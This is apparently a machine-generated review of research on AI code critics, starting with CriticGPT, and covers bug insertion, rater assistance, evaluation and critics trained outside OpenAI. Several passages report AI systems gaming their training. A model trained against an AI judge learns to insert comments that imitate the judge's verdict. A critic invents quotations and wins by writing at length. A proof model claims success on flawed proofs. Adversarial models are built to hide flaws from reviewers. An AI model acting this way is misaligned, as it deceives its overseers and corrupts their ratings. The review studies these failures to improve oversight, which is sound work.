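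McAleese and colleagues found the opposite, that inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than natural ones. But a rater had already caught each of their natural bugs, so the set left out the errors that raters overlook. Choi and colleagues kept errors whether or not anyone would have noticed them, so their dataset is the better model for one built by outside researchers.

### Replacing expert raters

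OpenAI's contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. Even so, the team found the contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular library, so crowdworkers without programming experience would be a poor substitute.

Rating critiques takes less expertise when the bugs are already known. A language model can probably judge well whether a critique mentions a described bug, because that means comparing two texts. Letting a model decide whether a complaint is a nitpick is riskier, because human raters often disagree about that. A small team could have a model compare critiques with the bug descriptions and save its experts for the overall rankings.

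Some researchers do without ratings by rewarding claims that a computer can check. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model reads a program and either declares it correct or gives an input on which it fails. Software then runs the program and a reference solution on that input. The model receives a reward of 0.3 for answering "correct" on any program, a set amount r for an input that exposes a real bug, and nothing for a false alarm. Reporting a bug therefore has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right, multiplied by r, exceeds 0.3. If r were 1, that chance would have to exceed 30 percent. Half of the training programs are correct, so that the model does not learn to call everything buggy.

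This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure whether a person would understand the explanation. It also gives no credit for a valid complaint about a problem that no single input reveals, such as misleading structure. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a reviewer for covering the points on a checklist, which allows a wider range of complaints. Its software writes the example review comments by comparing a deliberately altered version of the code with the version that developers accepted. Both approaches replace the reward model as well as the raters, so an outsider who adopts either is testing a variant of CriticGPT's recipe.

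### Matching the starting model

Every version of CriticGPT and ChatGPT in the study started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model), and so did their reward models. OpenAI could therefore attribute differences between the critics to their later training. The production version of ChatGPT had received more data and computing power than CriticGPT, so the team also trained a ChatGPT model with amounts closer to CriticGPT's.

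An outsider cannot obtain that checkpoint but can copy the design by picking one open model and training two copies with equal budgets, one on critique comparisons and the other on ordinary chat ratings. The same model should also write the programs, because a newer model critiquing an older model's code may find more bugs simply because it is the better programmer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, similarly trained two copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one to insert errors into math solutions and the other to find them. The maker of such a model has already trained it to follow instructions, and that training may have included code reviews. Starting from a model that has only learned to predict text avoids this problem, but outside researchers then have to teach it to follow the critique format.

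### Letting models insert the bugs

McAleese and colleagues called training models to insert bugs a natural next step. They expected these bugs to be closer to the errors an assistant really makes. Several groups have since automated bug insertion, mostly to train models that repair code.

The cheapest way to produce buggy programs needs no language model. Software changes one thing in a correct program, such as a "less than" sign or the end of a range, and keeps the changed program if it fails a test. *Honesty Is a Race* produced 7,358 buggy programs this way from a public set of 974 Python problems. OpenAI's contractors tampered with about the same number of programs by hand.

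Bugs like these are easier to catch than real ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 hardware designs, with 12 language models as reviewers. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, made by other language models, and 9 of 504 mechanical ones. The numbers are small, but 10 of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mechanical ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own mistake is in code generated to look right. Mechanical bugs could enlarge a dataset, but many would fail a strict version of OpenAI's three-attempt check.

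Another method is to ask a language model to introduce a bug. *Tricky²* asks for exactly one bug from a fixed list of types, has the model report its type and position, and forbids comments. The prompt in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) forbids comments that hint at the bug or copy the original code. It has the model delete whole pieces of a project and weaken the tests that would detect the damage. This may be useful for training repair agents, but removing large parts of a project is very different from introducing a subtle bug into a short answer.

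Models that insert bugs on purpose also tend to produce the same few kinds. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to insert bugs into software projects, and most of the bugs involved either inconsistent stored data or unintended changes to shared data. When they instead told it to add a feature and kept the attempts that broke existing tests, the bugs were more varied and closer to those in human-written code. These accidental bugs were also harder to fix, with Claude fixing 41 percent of them compared with 55 percent of the intentional ones.

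Repair models learned more from the accidental bugs, scoring about two percentage points higher with roughly half as much training data. But these bugs involved changes to four files on average, far more code than CriticGPT could read. They also had no author who could describe them, so a model wrote the bug reports from the failed tests. For short programs, the closest equivalent is to collect failed solutions as Choi and colleagues did.

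A model can also learn from real mistakes how to insert bugs. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected submissions that are at least 70 percent alike. The model learns to write the edit that turns the accepted version into the rejected one, and it produced 12,629 buggy programs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse. In one variant, a model first describes the intended bug in words, and another program then inserts it. This variant is attractive for training critics because the description could replace the comment a contractor would have written.

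Inserted bugs can at least look real to people. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 participants with Python experience tried to tell real bugs from synthetic ones and were right 55 percent of the time. They mistook more than half of the synthetic bugs for real ones. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants, and each bug could look plausible even if the set contained too many of one kind.

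#### Bugs that adapt to the critic

OpenAI's contractors made bugs harder by testing them on a critic. Researchers can automate this too, by rewarding the inserting model when another model fails to deal with its bugs. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes two cases in which such training made the bugs more useful for teaching a repair model. The risk is that the inserting model produces bugs that are hard but bizarre. *ATGen* (2025), which trains a model to write tests, similarly warns that bugs created for training may teach the model to detect artificial flaws.

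Choi and colleagues observed this drift. They trained one model both to insert bugs and to repair them, with a reward for inserting bugs that it could repair only some of the time. Its repair rate on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited. The researchers then added 900 reference bugs from people and models, rewarded the model for inserting edits that resembled them, and mixed them into the repair training. The average repair rate across four sources of bugs rose from 29 to 36 percent. Even 50 reference bugs helped, and a small lab could collect that many by hand.

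*SPC* comes closest to testing whether inserted errors can train a critic, though in math instead of code. Chen and colleagues used human-labeled solution steps to teach one model to turn correct steps into wrong ones. They accepted a wrong step only if a solver succeeded at least 75 percent of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the altered one. The critic earned a reward for catching the error, and the inserting model earned one when the critic missed it. After two rounds, the critic's average score on a benchmark of human-labeled steps rose from 70.8 to 77.7 percent.

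The two models had to be evenly matched. In the second round, the updated inserting model fooled the updated critic only 13 percent of the time, and training on those contests lowered the critic's score from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. Chen and colleagues got the better result when they pitted the inserting model against the earlier critic, which it fooled 33 percent of the time. An outsider who automates tampering should therefore monitor how often the bugs get past the critic, and should not assume the latest critic is the best opponent.

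Kirchner and colleagues proposed their sneaky prover for the same job. In later rounds, the flaws in its solutions became more localized, and people with limited time became worse at recognizing the solutions as wrong. The researchers call the pilot study with people potentially flawed, and participants still correctly judged most of the solutions. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) compared a training method modeled on theirs with two others, again in math. Errors from that method were harder for other models to correct than errors from training without an adversary. The hardest errors to correct came from a game in which the model inserting errors competed directly against the model diagnosing them.

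A sneaky prover would need some changes before it could replace a contractor. It writes a whole solution instead of editing one and is instructed not to reveal the flaw, so someone else has to locate and describe the error. For code, it would also need tests in place of an answer key.

Models can already produce many bugs that are hard to catch, but the evidence that these bugs are realistic enough is weaker. A sensible plan for a small lab is to have a model insert and describe most of the bugs, confirm them with tests, and add some natural errors and a few hundred bugs written by experienced programmers. To test whether machine-made bugs can replace human ones, the lab could train one critic on the human bugs and another on an equal number of machine-made bugs, then compare the two on natural errors.

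## Judging whether a critic works

A single score per critique isn't enough to compare two critics, because a critique can describe a serious bug correctly and also report another that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors score several properties of each critique, and CriticGPT looks much better on some than on others.

### The measures

Most of the results are based on five questions from the rating form: whether a critique mentions the specified bug (critique-bug inclusion), whether it covers every severe problem (comprehensiveness), whether it contains nitpicks, whether it contains hallucinated bugs, and how good it is overall compared with the others.

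Contractors did not know who or what had written each critique. In any pair, the critique with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. McAleese and colleagues also convert the wins into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. This uses the same formula as reward models but on a different scale, with 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400) in place of the power of e. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

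Longer critiques score higher on bug inclusion and comprehensiveness, but they also contain more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Suppose each comment has a 20 percent chance of hitting the specified bug and a 10 percent chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two comments catches the bug 36 percent of the time and contains a false claim 19 percent of the time. With five comments, those figures rise to 67 and 41 percent, although the critic is no better at reading code. Real comments aren't independent, but McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones.

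A high rate of bug inclusion therefore means little without the rate of false claims. The fairest way to compare critics is to vary the length of each one's output, for example with the search bonus, and plot missed problems against false claims. One critic is clearly better if it misses fewer problems at the same rate of false claims. McAleese and colleagues drew such curves but do not know which point on a curve would be best for collecting ratings.

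### CriticGPT against people and ChatGPT

The main results come from natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. Contractors had a description of each bug when they compared critiques.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate of the first | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1 | 58–67 |
| Person with CriticGPT against person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8 | 56–65 |
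| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8 | 57–69 |

A 69 percent interval extends only about one standard error to each side. Most papers report 95 percent intervals, which are nearly twice as wide. The last column shows the published intervals widened to 95 percent, and all three still exclude 50 percent. The differences between the three win rates are too small to distinguish from chance.

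When OpenAI announced the second result, it wrote that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often another contractor preferred the critique written with help. It doesn't show that the people with help were more often right about the code.

In the assisted condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already in the text box. They mostly improved it by filtering its comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less frequently. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than unassisted people's.

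The models' lead over people was larger on inserted bugs, where contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, also caught many more of these bugs than people did, so a large part of the lead did not depend on special training. McAleese and colleagues think people did badly mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or faced very hard bugs. An outsider could test this by asking people for as many comments as the critic makes.

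The best evidence for the training itself comes from comparing CriticGPT with a ChatGPT model whose training budget was closer to its own. Even without the search step, CriticGPT covered more of the problems in natural bugs and made fewer false claims than this model. Compared with the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training, CriticGPT without search made fewer false claims but could be less comprehensive.

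The paper estimates that CriticGPT's training has about the same effect as using 30 times the pretraining compute. This estimate applies to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT trained on. It doesn't carry over to natural bugs, where ChatGPT was sometimes more comprehensive than CriticGPT.

Both test sets contain only programs with known bugs, so the headline results don't cover correct programs, where a hallucinated bug could persuade a rater to mark down a good answer. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about hallucinated bugs, but doesn't say how often.

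### Problems in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, without its search step, on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of the answers were not code. Contractors reviewed the answers CriticGPT flagged, using its critiques, and in 24 percent of these reviews they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6 percent of answers first marked as flawless.

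The 24 percent is a share of the answers CriticGPT flagged, while the 6 percent is a share of all the answers rated flawless that second raters checked, so the figures don't show that CriticGPT finds four times as many problems as a second rater. Converting the first figure to a share of all answers requires the proportion that CriticGPT flagged, which the paper does not give. If it flagged half of them, the reviews would have exposed problems in 12 percent of all answers. If it flagged one in ten, they would have exposed problems in 2.4 percent, fewer than the second raters found. If it flagged one in four, both methods would have found problems in 6 percent, but the critic's method would have needed only a quarter as many human reviews.

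The result suggests that flagged answers are a good use of a reviewer's time, but it is less clear why. The flagged answers may have been worse to begin with, or the critiques may have helped contractors see real problems or led them to see problems that weren't there. An outsider could separate these explanations by having some raters review flagged answers without the critiques and asking experts to check every lowered rating.

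### Flaws a model detects but cannot describe

Saunders and colleagues call the difference between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to describe them the discriminator-critique gap. To measure it, they start with several answers to the same question and choose the best one in two ways:

1. A discriminator, which is a model trained to tell good answers from bad ones, picks the answer it scores highest. The average quality of these picks is D.
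2. The researchers pick the answer whose critique describes the least severe flaw. The average quality of these picks is C.

If D is higher than C, the model detects flaws that its critiques don't convey. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the model supplies the discriminator's scores but an outside judge decides how severe each critique is. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this explains why C was higher than D on three of their artificial tasks.

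McAleese and colleagues tried to study the gap with the classifiers they had trained to recognize tampered code. If such a discriminator detected every bug the model could find, a critic should rarely catch one that the discriminator missed. But in the tenth of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54 percent of the inserted bugs. The discriminator therefore failed to detect many of the bugs that a model of this kind can find.

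"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" did not measure how many bugs CriticGPT could detect but not describe, so that number is unknown. An outside researcher who trains a discriminator should not treat its score as the upper limit for a critic.

### Whether people judge code better

A good critique is useful to RLHF only if it helps the rater reach the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested this with programming-competition problems, where automatic tests show which solutions work. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard problems and paired one that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Some saw a critique of each solution.

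The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because ChatGPT had many attempts at each problem while the critic had one attempt per solution. The critic was also an early version without the search step, so the test is weak evidence about the final CriticGPT. Still, it is the paper's only direct measurement of whether critiques make people's verdicts more accurate.

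Newer models do better on a similar task, at least with AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions, with and without a critic. They scored the judge's accuracy, weighting correct and incorrect solutions equally. On 976 competition problems, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen critic raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge by 7 or 14 points, depending on the prompt. Two other pairs showed no significant gain on the same problems, but both pairs tested on logic puzzles improved significantly.

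Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims. Where critics didn't help, judges tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models. The hypothesis would fit the 2024 result if the early critic was no better than the contractors at telling the solutions apart.

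#### Experiments with developers

The most relevant public experiment with people is also discouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short Java and Python programs with planted issues, most of which concerned maintainability and documentation. The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions: working alone, starting from a GPT-4 review, or starting from a review that was presented as automatic and listed every planted issue.

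Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those working alone. But the extra issues tended to be less severe, and both groups found a median of 50 percent of the planted issues. GPT-4's review already listed 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so developers who read it added few of their own. They focused on the lines it mentioned, while developers working alone commented on a wider variety of lines.

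Developers given the complete review usually reported every planted issue, but they still had to check each comment, so they didn't finish significantly faster. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automatic review only after people have written their own.

This matches what OpenAI's contractors did with pre-filled critiques, cutting from them more often than adding to them. In both studies, the critic largely determined which problems the final review covered. That works well if the critic is thorough, but a person may overlook a bug because the critic did. GPT-4 is an old model and had no special training for the task, so a modern critic would probably catch more, though the distraction could remain. Tufano and colleagues published their materials and data, so an outsider could rerun the experiment with a new critic.

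Developers may want the AI's review to come first. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that offers its review up front with one that waits for questions. Developers generally preferred the up-front review, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

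Trust and agreement are also poor substitutes for accuracy, since neither shows whether a recommendation was right. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants trusted the AI most when it gave comments and detailed explanations within the code. They followed its recommendation most often, 89 percent of the time, when it gave only the comments.

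#### Reports from working developers

The largest source on current tools in daily use is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,590 developers at a multinational software company. Of the respondents, 78 percent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent thought it had made them worse. Yet 54 percent said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, while 42 percent reported nitpicks and 35 percent reported inaccurate comments that often. Almost half worried at least half the time about relying on AI too much.

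These are opinions, and developers can't count the bugs that they and the AI both missed. Still, the complaints are about the same problems that OpenAI measured with its rating form in 2024. An AI reviewer also doesn't necessarily save time overall. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer on average to close.

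### The untested link to a better model

OpenAI assumed, but did not test, that ratings made with a critic's help would produce a better model. An ideal test would be to collect one set of ratings with a critic's help and one without, train a model on each, and compare the code the two models write. Finding the best balance between missed and hallucinated bugs would require repeating the test for each setting of the critic.

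The assumption could fail because critics introduce mistakes. A reward model can average out raters' random mistakes over many examples, but not a mistake that a critic makes the same way every time. In the file example from the start, CriticGPT also complained that the function opens files only for reading, though the user never asked to write to them. If raters regularly accepted such complaints, the reward model would favor programs with unnecessary features, and ChatGPT would learn to add them.

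Some evidence supports part of the chain. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on human ratings collected with different amounts of help for the raters. Ratings by people who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. When people also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. When they followed a strict procedure that included search engines and AI assistants, the gain was 3.2 points.

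The same people rated three different sets of data, which could account for differences of up to about 0.6 points. The strict procedure's advantage is much larger than that. But the help came from general tools and stricter rules, not a trained critic, and the comparison did not include models trained with such reward models.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, examines the final trained model, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained a Gemini model on math problems and rewarded solutions that a weaker Gemini model judged correct. In one version, the model being trained also acted as a critic and was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

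Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that imitated the judge's verdict. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without it, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training against an answer key gave an accuracy of 77.3 percent.

This is good evidence that criticism during training can produce a better model, but the critic had to learn alongside the model it criticized. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues got no better results with a fixed critic than with no critic. That could be a problem for CriticGPT, which would stay fixed between updates while ChatGPT learned. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments also learned to nitpick, and it invented quotations when they weakened the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by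 writing at length. Human raters might be harder to fool, or they might have different weaknesses.

An outsider could test the link on a small scale by adapting Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which automatic tests supply the true answers. They trained one model directly on the test results. People who checked its programs became more confident, and their confidence better matched how often they were right. That model could show how much room for improvement there is. The outsider would add two reward models, one trained on unassisted human ratings and one on ratings by people with a critic.

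A version that needs even less compute skips reinforcement learning. A model writes 16 programs for each task, each reward model selects the one it scores highest, and hidden tests show which reward model selects better programs. This would show whether the critic improved the ratings, but not whether a model could learn to exploit the critic's mistakes over a long training run.

### What an outsider can test

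Outsiders can test most of the general claims with new models, programs and raters, but they cannot check OpenAI's exact figures without its data.

| Claim | With new materials | What only OpenAI's data would allow |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer CriticGPT's critiques to human ones and ChatGPT's | Compare an open critic with people and with a chat model that had equal training | Checking the 62.8 and 62.7 percent |
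| People write better critiques with a critic's help | Give some reviewers a critic and have others rate the results blind | Checking the 60.4 percent |
| Teams hallucinate fewer bugs than the critic alone | Count false claims before and after people edit the critiques | Seeing which comments contractors deleted |
| Critic training is worth 30 times the compute | Estimate a new factor with open models of several sizes | Checking the extrapolation for GPT-4 |
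| Critics find problems in "flawless" answers | Repeat the test on public ratings and report the share flagged | Putting the 24 and 6 percent on the same basis |
| Critics catch bugs that discriminators miss | Train both from the same open model | Examining the cases behind the 54 percent |
| Critiques don't help people judge competition code | Repeat the test with a stronger critic and public problems | Analyzing the original verdicts |
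| Better ratings lead to a better model | Run the small programming experiment | Measuring the effect on ChatGPT |

Replicating one of these claims would show that the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4 or OpenAI's contractors. A failure to replicate would be less informative and would not prove OpenAI wrong, because a weaker critic or different raters could explain it.

### A checklist for testing a new critic

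- Choose the main measure before seeing any results. For a critic meant to help raters, it should be the share of correct verdicts.
- Test on natural errors, including ones that no rater has noticed, and report inserted bugs separately. Public collections with expert error labels, such as the one by Recchia and colleagues, can extend the test beyond code.
- Make about half of the programs correct, and record how often the critic persuades people to reject them.
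- Before paying raters, check whether the critic can tell working programs from failing ones better than they can.
- Compare people alone, the critic alone, people with the critic, and people with critiques from an ordinary chat model. If the budget allows, add a group that sees the critique only after writing its own review.
- Report the number of comments per critique, and count every false comment instead of just noting whether there is one.
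- State what each percentage is a share of, including how many answers the critic flagged.
- Plan for about 200 independent comparisons to distinguish a 60 percent win rate from an even split, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Several comparisons of the same program count for less than the same number spread over different programs.
- Publish the programs, critiques and individual ratings, with 95 percent intervals for the main results.

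## Critics built outside OpenAI

Several groups trained critics in 2025 and 2026 without CriticGPT's data or weights. Most of these learned from results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, rather than from people's ratings of critiques. Training this way is much cheaper, but it doesn't show whether the critic helps a person judge an answer, which was CriticGPT's purpose.

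Four projects show the range of approaches. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a code critic from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one model trained to find flaws in mathematical proofs and another trained to check whether the flaws exist. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents written feedback collected for NVIDIA from thousands of people. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic built from records of real programming sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

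| Project | Model | Training signal | Main result | Publicly available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Whether a revised program passes its tests | Success on competition problems rose from 7.9 to 11.8% after one critique | Starting model and training problems |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Expert scores for proofs and critiques, later automatic labels | 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition | Weights and prompts |
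| HelpSteer3 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Feedback and edits written by people | Score on a benchmark of hard chat questions rose from 85.0 to 87.0 | Data and weights |
| OpenHands critic | 4 billion parameters | Whether the agent's code survives, plus labels from OpenAI's o3 | Picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% at random | Weights, labeling prompts and code |

### What the critics learned from

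McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks with no automatic way to check the answer, so they needed people to rate critiques. CTRL gives up that ambition and works only where tests exist. Xie and colleagues consider it hard to score a critique directly, so they score what another model does with it:

1. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Coder writes a program for a competition problem.
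2. The critic reads both and writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
3. The fixed copy revises its program in light of the critique.
4. Software runs the tests. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

The team first tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used. PPO relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward, and those estimates were too noisy, so they switched to GRPO, which doesn't need one. If all the sampled critiques of a program succeed or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program, so training concentrates on programs where the wording of the critique affects whether it succeeds.

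Few critiques lead to a working revision at first, so Xie and colleagues began with a warm-up stage. They ran each program and gave the model a hint based on the result. If the program failed some tests, the hint included the error message and the test. If it failed completely, the hint was to start again. The model wrote critiques with these hints, and the team then trained it to produce the same critiques without them. The training problems came from TACO, a public collection of 26,443 problems, which the team cut to 18,820 by removing some that had faulty tests or overlapped with the benchmarks.

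*Critique-Coder* (2025) uses a related reward to improve a model's programming. The model is trained to write programs and is also rewarded for correctly judging whether given solutions work. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 59.0 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a version trained only on writing programs. A version trained only on judging did worse than one trained only on writing, so judging code well doesn't automatically carry over to writing it.

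Tests are less useful outside benchmarks. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains that working developers change their goals partway through and that there is usually no test of whether the agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues at OpenHands instead used code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final version developers accept.

They could compute this for only about 4 percent of 151,837 segments, each of which is one user request and the agent's work on it. To learn from the rest, they had o3 label every segment for 24 features. Thirteen of these are faults in the agent's work, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Most of the others describe how the user responded, for example by asking the agent to undo a change. The model learned to predict both the labels and code survival. Although its developers call it a critic, it produces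 scores and no written critique, so it can't show a reviewer which line is faulty.

Proofs have no tests either, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Their critic, which they call a verifier, writes an analysis of a proof and then scores the proof. Its basic reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, so giving 0.5 to a proof they scored 0 earns half the full reward.

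HelpSteer3 is the main counterexample to the move away from human feedback. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took questions from public collections of chatbot conversations and had various openly available models answer them. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote comments of two to ten sentences on the answers, and other people edited some of the answers to follow the comments. Code reviewers needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree or experience in software engineering, and nobody was allowed to use a language model.

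The released data includes feedback on 81,642 answers, 18,404 of them about code. CriticGPT was trained on an estimated 7,300 human critiques, so outsiders now have more human feedback on code than OpenAI used, at least by number of answers. The license permits commercial use.

But the two datasets serve different purposes. NVIDIA's reviewers judged how helpful an answer was overall, and the company encouraged them to mention whether code had enough comments and followed good style. OpenAI's contractors would probably have called some of those remarks nitpicks. Nobody inserted bugs into the HelpSteer3 answers, so there is no list of known errors to grade critiques against. The reviewers also didn't rank several critiques of the same answer, and a reward model like CriticGPT's needs those rankings. An outsider can use the feedback to train a model to write reviews like a person's, but would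 have to collect rankings separately.

### How much the critics helped

CTRL clearly improved on its starting model. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9 percent on the first try. Revising its answers once raised this to 8.4 percent with its own critiques before critic training, 10.7 percent with critiques from GPT-4o, and 11.8 percent with critiques from CTRL. After five rounds with CTRL, it solved 16.2 percent. Because the untrained model's critiques added only 0.5 percentage points, a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

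The critic also helped a stronger programmer, GPT-4o, whose success rate on the same problems rose from 20.6 to 25.5 percent over five rounds with CTRL. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, which depends on weaker critics being useful to stronger models. On LiveCodeBench, however, CTRL helped GPT-4o less than untrained Qwen did. One critique from CTRL brought GPT-4o's success rate to 33.4 percent, while one from untrained Qwen brought it to 35.4 percent.

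DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results don't rely on the model's self-evaluation. The system used a great deal of computation. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in total, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores show that the proof writer and the verifier work well together, but not how much the verifier contributed.

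The OpenHands critic scores an agent's attempts at a programming task and picks the best one. On tasks where at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed, the critic's choice from eight attempts was right 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for a random choice. When the agent instead stopped at the first attempt that scored above a threshold, it needed 1.35 attempts on average, and its success rate was 17.7 percentage points higher than with a random choice.

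The gains from HelpSteer3 are harder to attribute to feedback. NVIDIA's team trained one model to comment on answers and another to edit them. Using both raised one model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat questions, from 85.0 to 87.0, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. In a more direct comparison, an editing model given the feedback scored 86.4 and one without it scored 84.5. On a benchmark of easy questions, the editing model did better without feedback. Feedback may be worth adding only on hard questions, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

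### False complaints

A verifier trained only to match expert scores can receive full reward for a made-up complaint. Suppose a proof has a gap in its third step and experts gave it 0. If the verifier also gives it 0 but places the error in the first step, which is correct, its reward is still 1. Shao and colleagues recognized this problem in their own design and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to review the verifier's analyses.

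To train the meta-verifier, experts read analyses and scored them on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the proof's score. The verifier's score reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so in the example, a rating of 0 for the false complaint reduces the whole reward to 0. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced both those ratings and part of the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that get high ratings without being more accurate. Ratings from new human experts would be better evidence that the verifier hallucinated fewer flaws.

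The meta-verifier also let the team replace human labeling. If a verifier detects a subtle flaw in only 20 percent of attempts, 16 independent attempts will detect it at least once 97 percent of the time. But false positives accumulate too. If each analysis of a correct proof has a 5 percent chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, 16 independent analyses will report at least one 56 percent of the time. Running the verifier many times is therefore useful only if something, such as the meta-verifier, filters out the false positives.

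In Shao and colleagues' procedure, when an analysis reports a problem in a proof, the meta-verifier reviews that analysis several times and counts it as valid if most of the reviews confirm the problem. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough analyses with that score are valid. It receives a 1 if no reported problem is confirmed, and the team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgment.

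The same ratings can also train a model not to overlook its own mistakes. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to grade its own proof, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward so that 76 percent came from the quality of the proof and 24 percent from an accurate self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it describes the flaws correctly and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

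CTRL has no such reviewer. Its critic loses reward for a false complaint only when the complaint leads the other model to break a working program. After the warm-up stage, the critic's advice fixed 3.5 percent of all CodeContests programs but broke 3.0 percent, a net gain of only 0.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning raised the share fixed to 4.7 percent and reduced the share broken to 0.9 percent. Only 7.9 percent of the programs worked initially, so the warm-up critic's advice broke about 38 percent of the working programs, and the final critic's advice broke about 11 percent.

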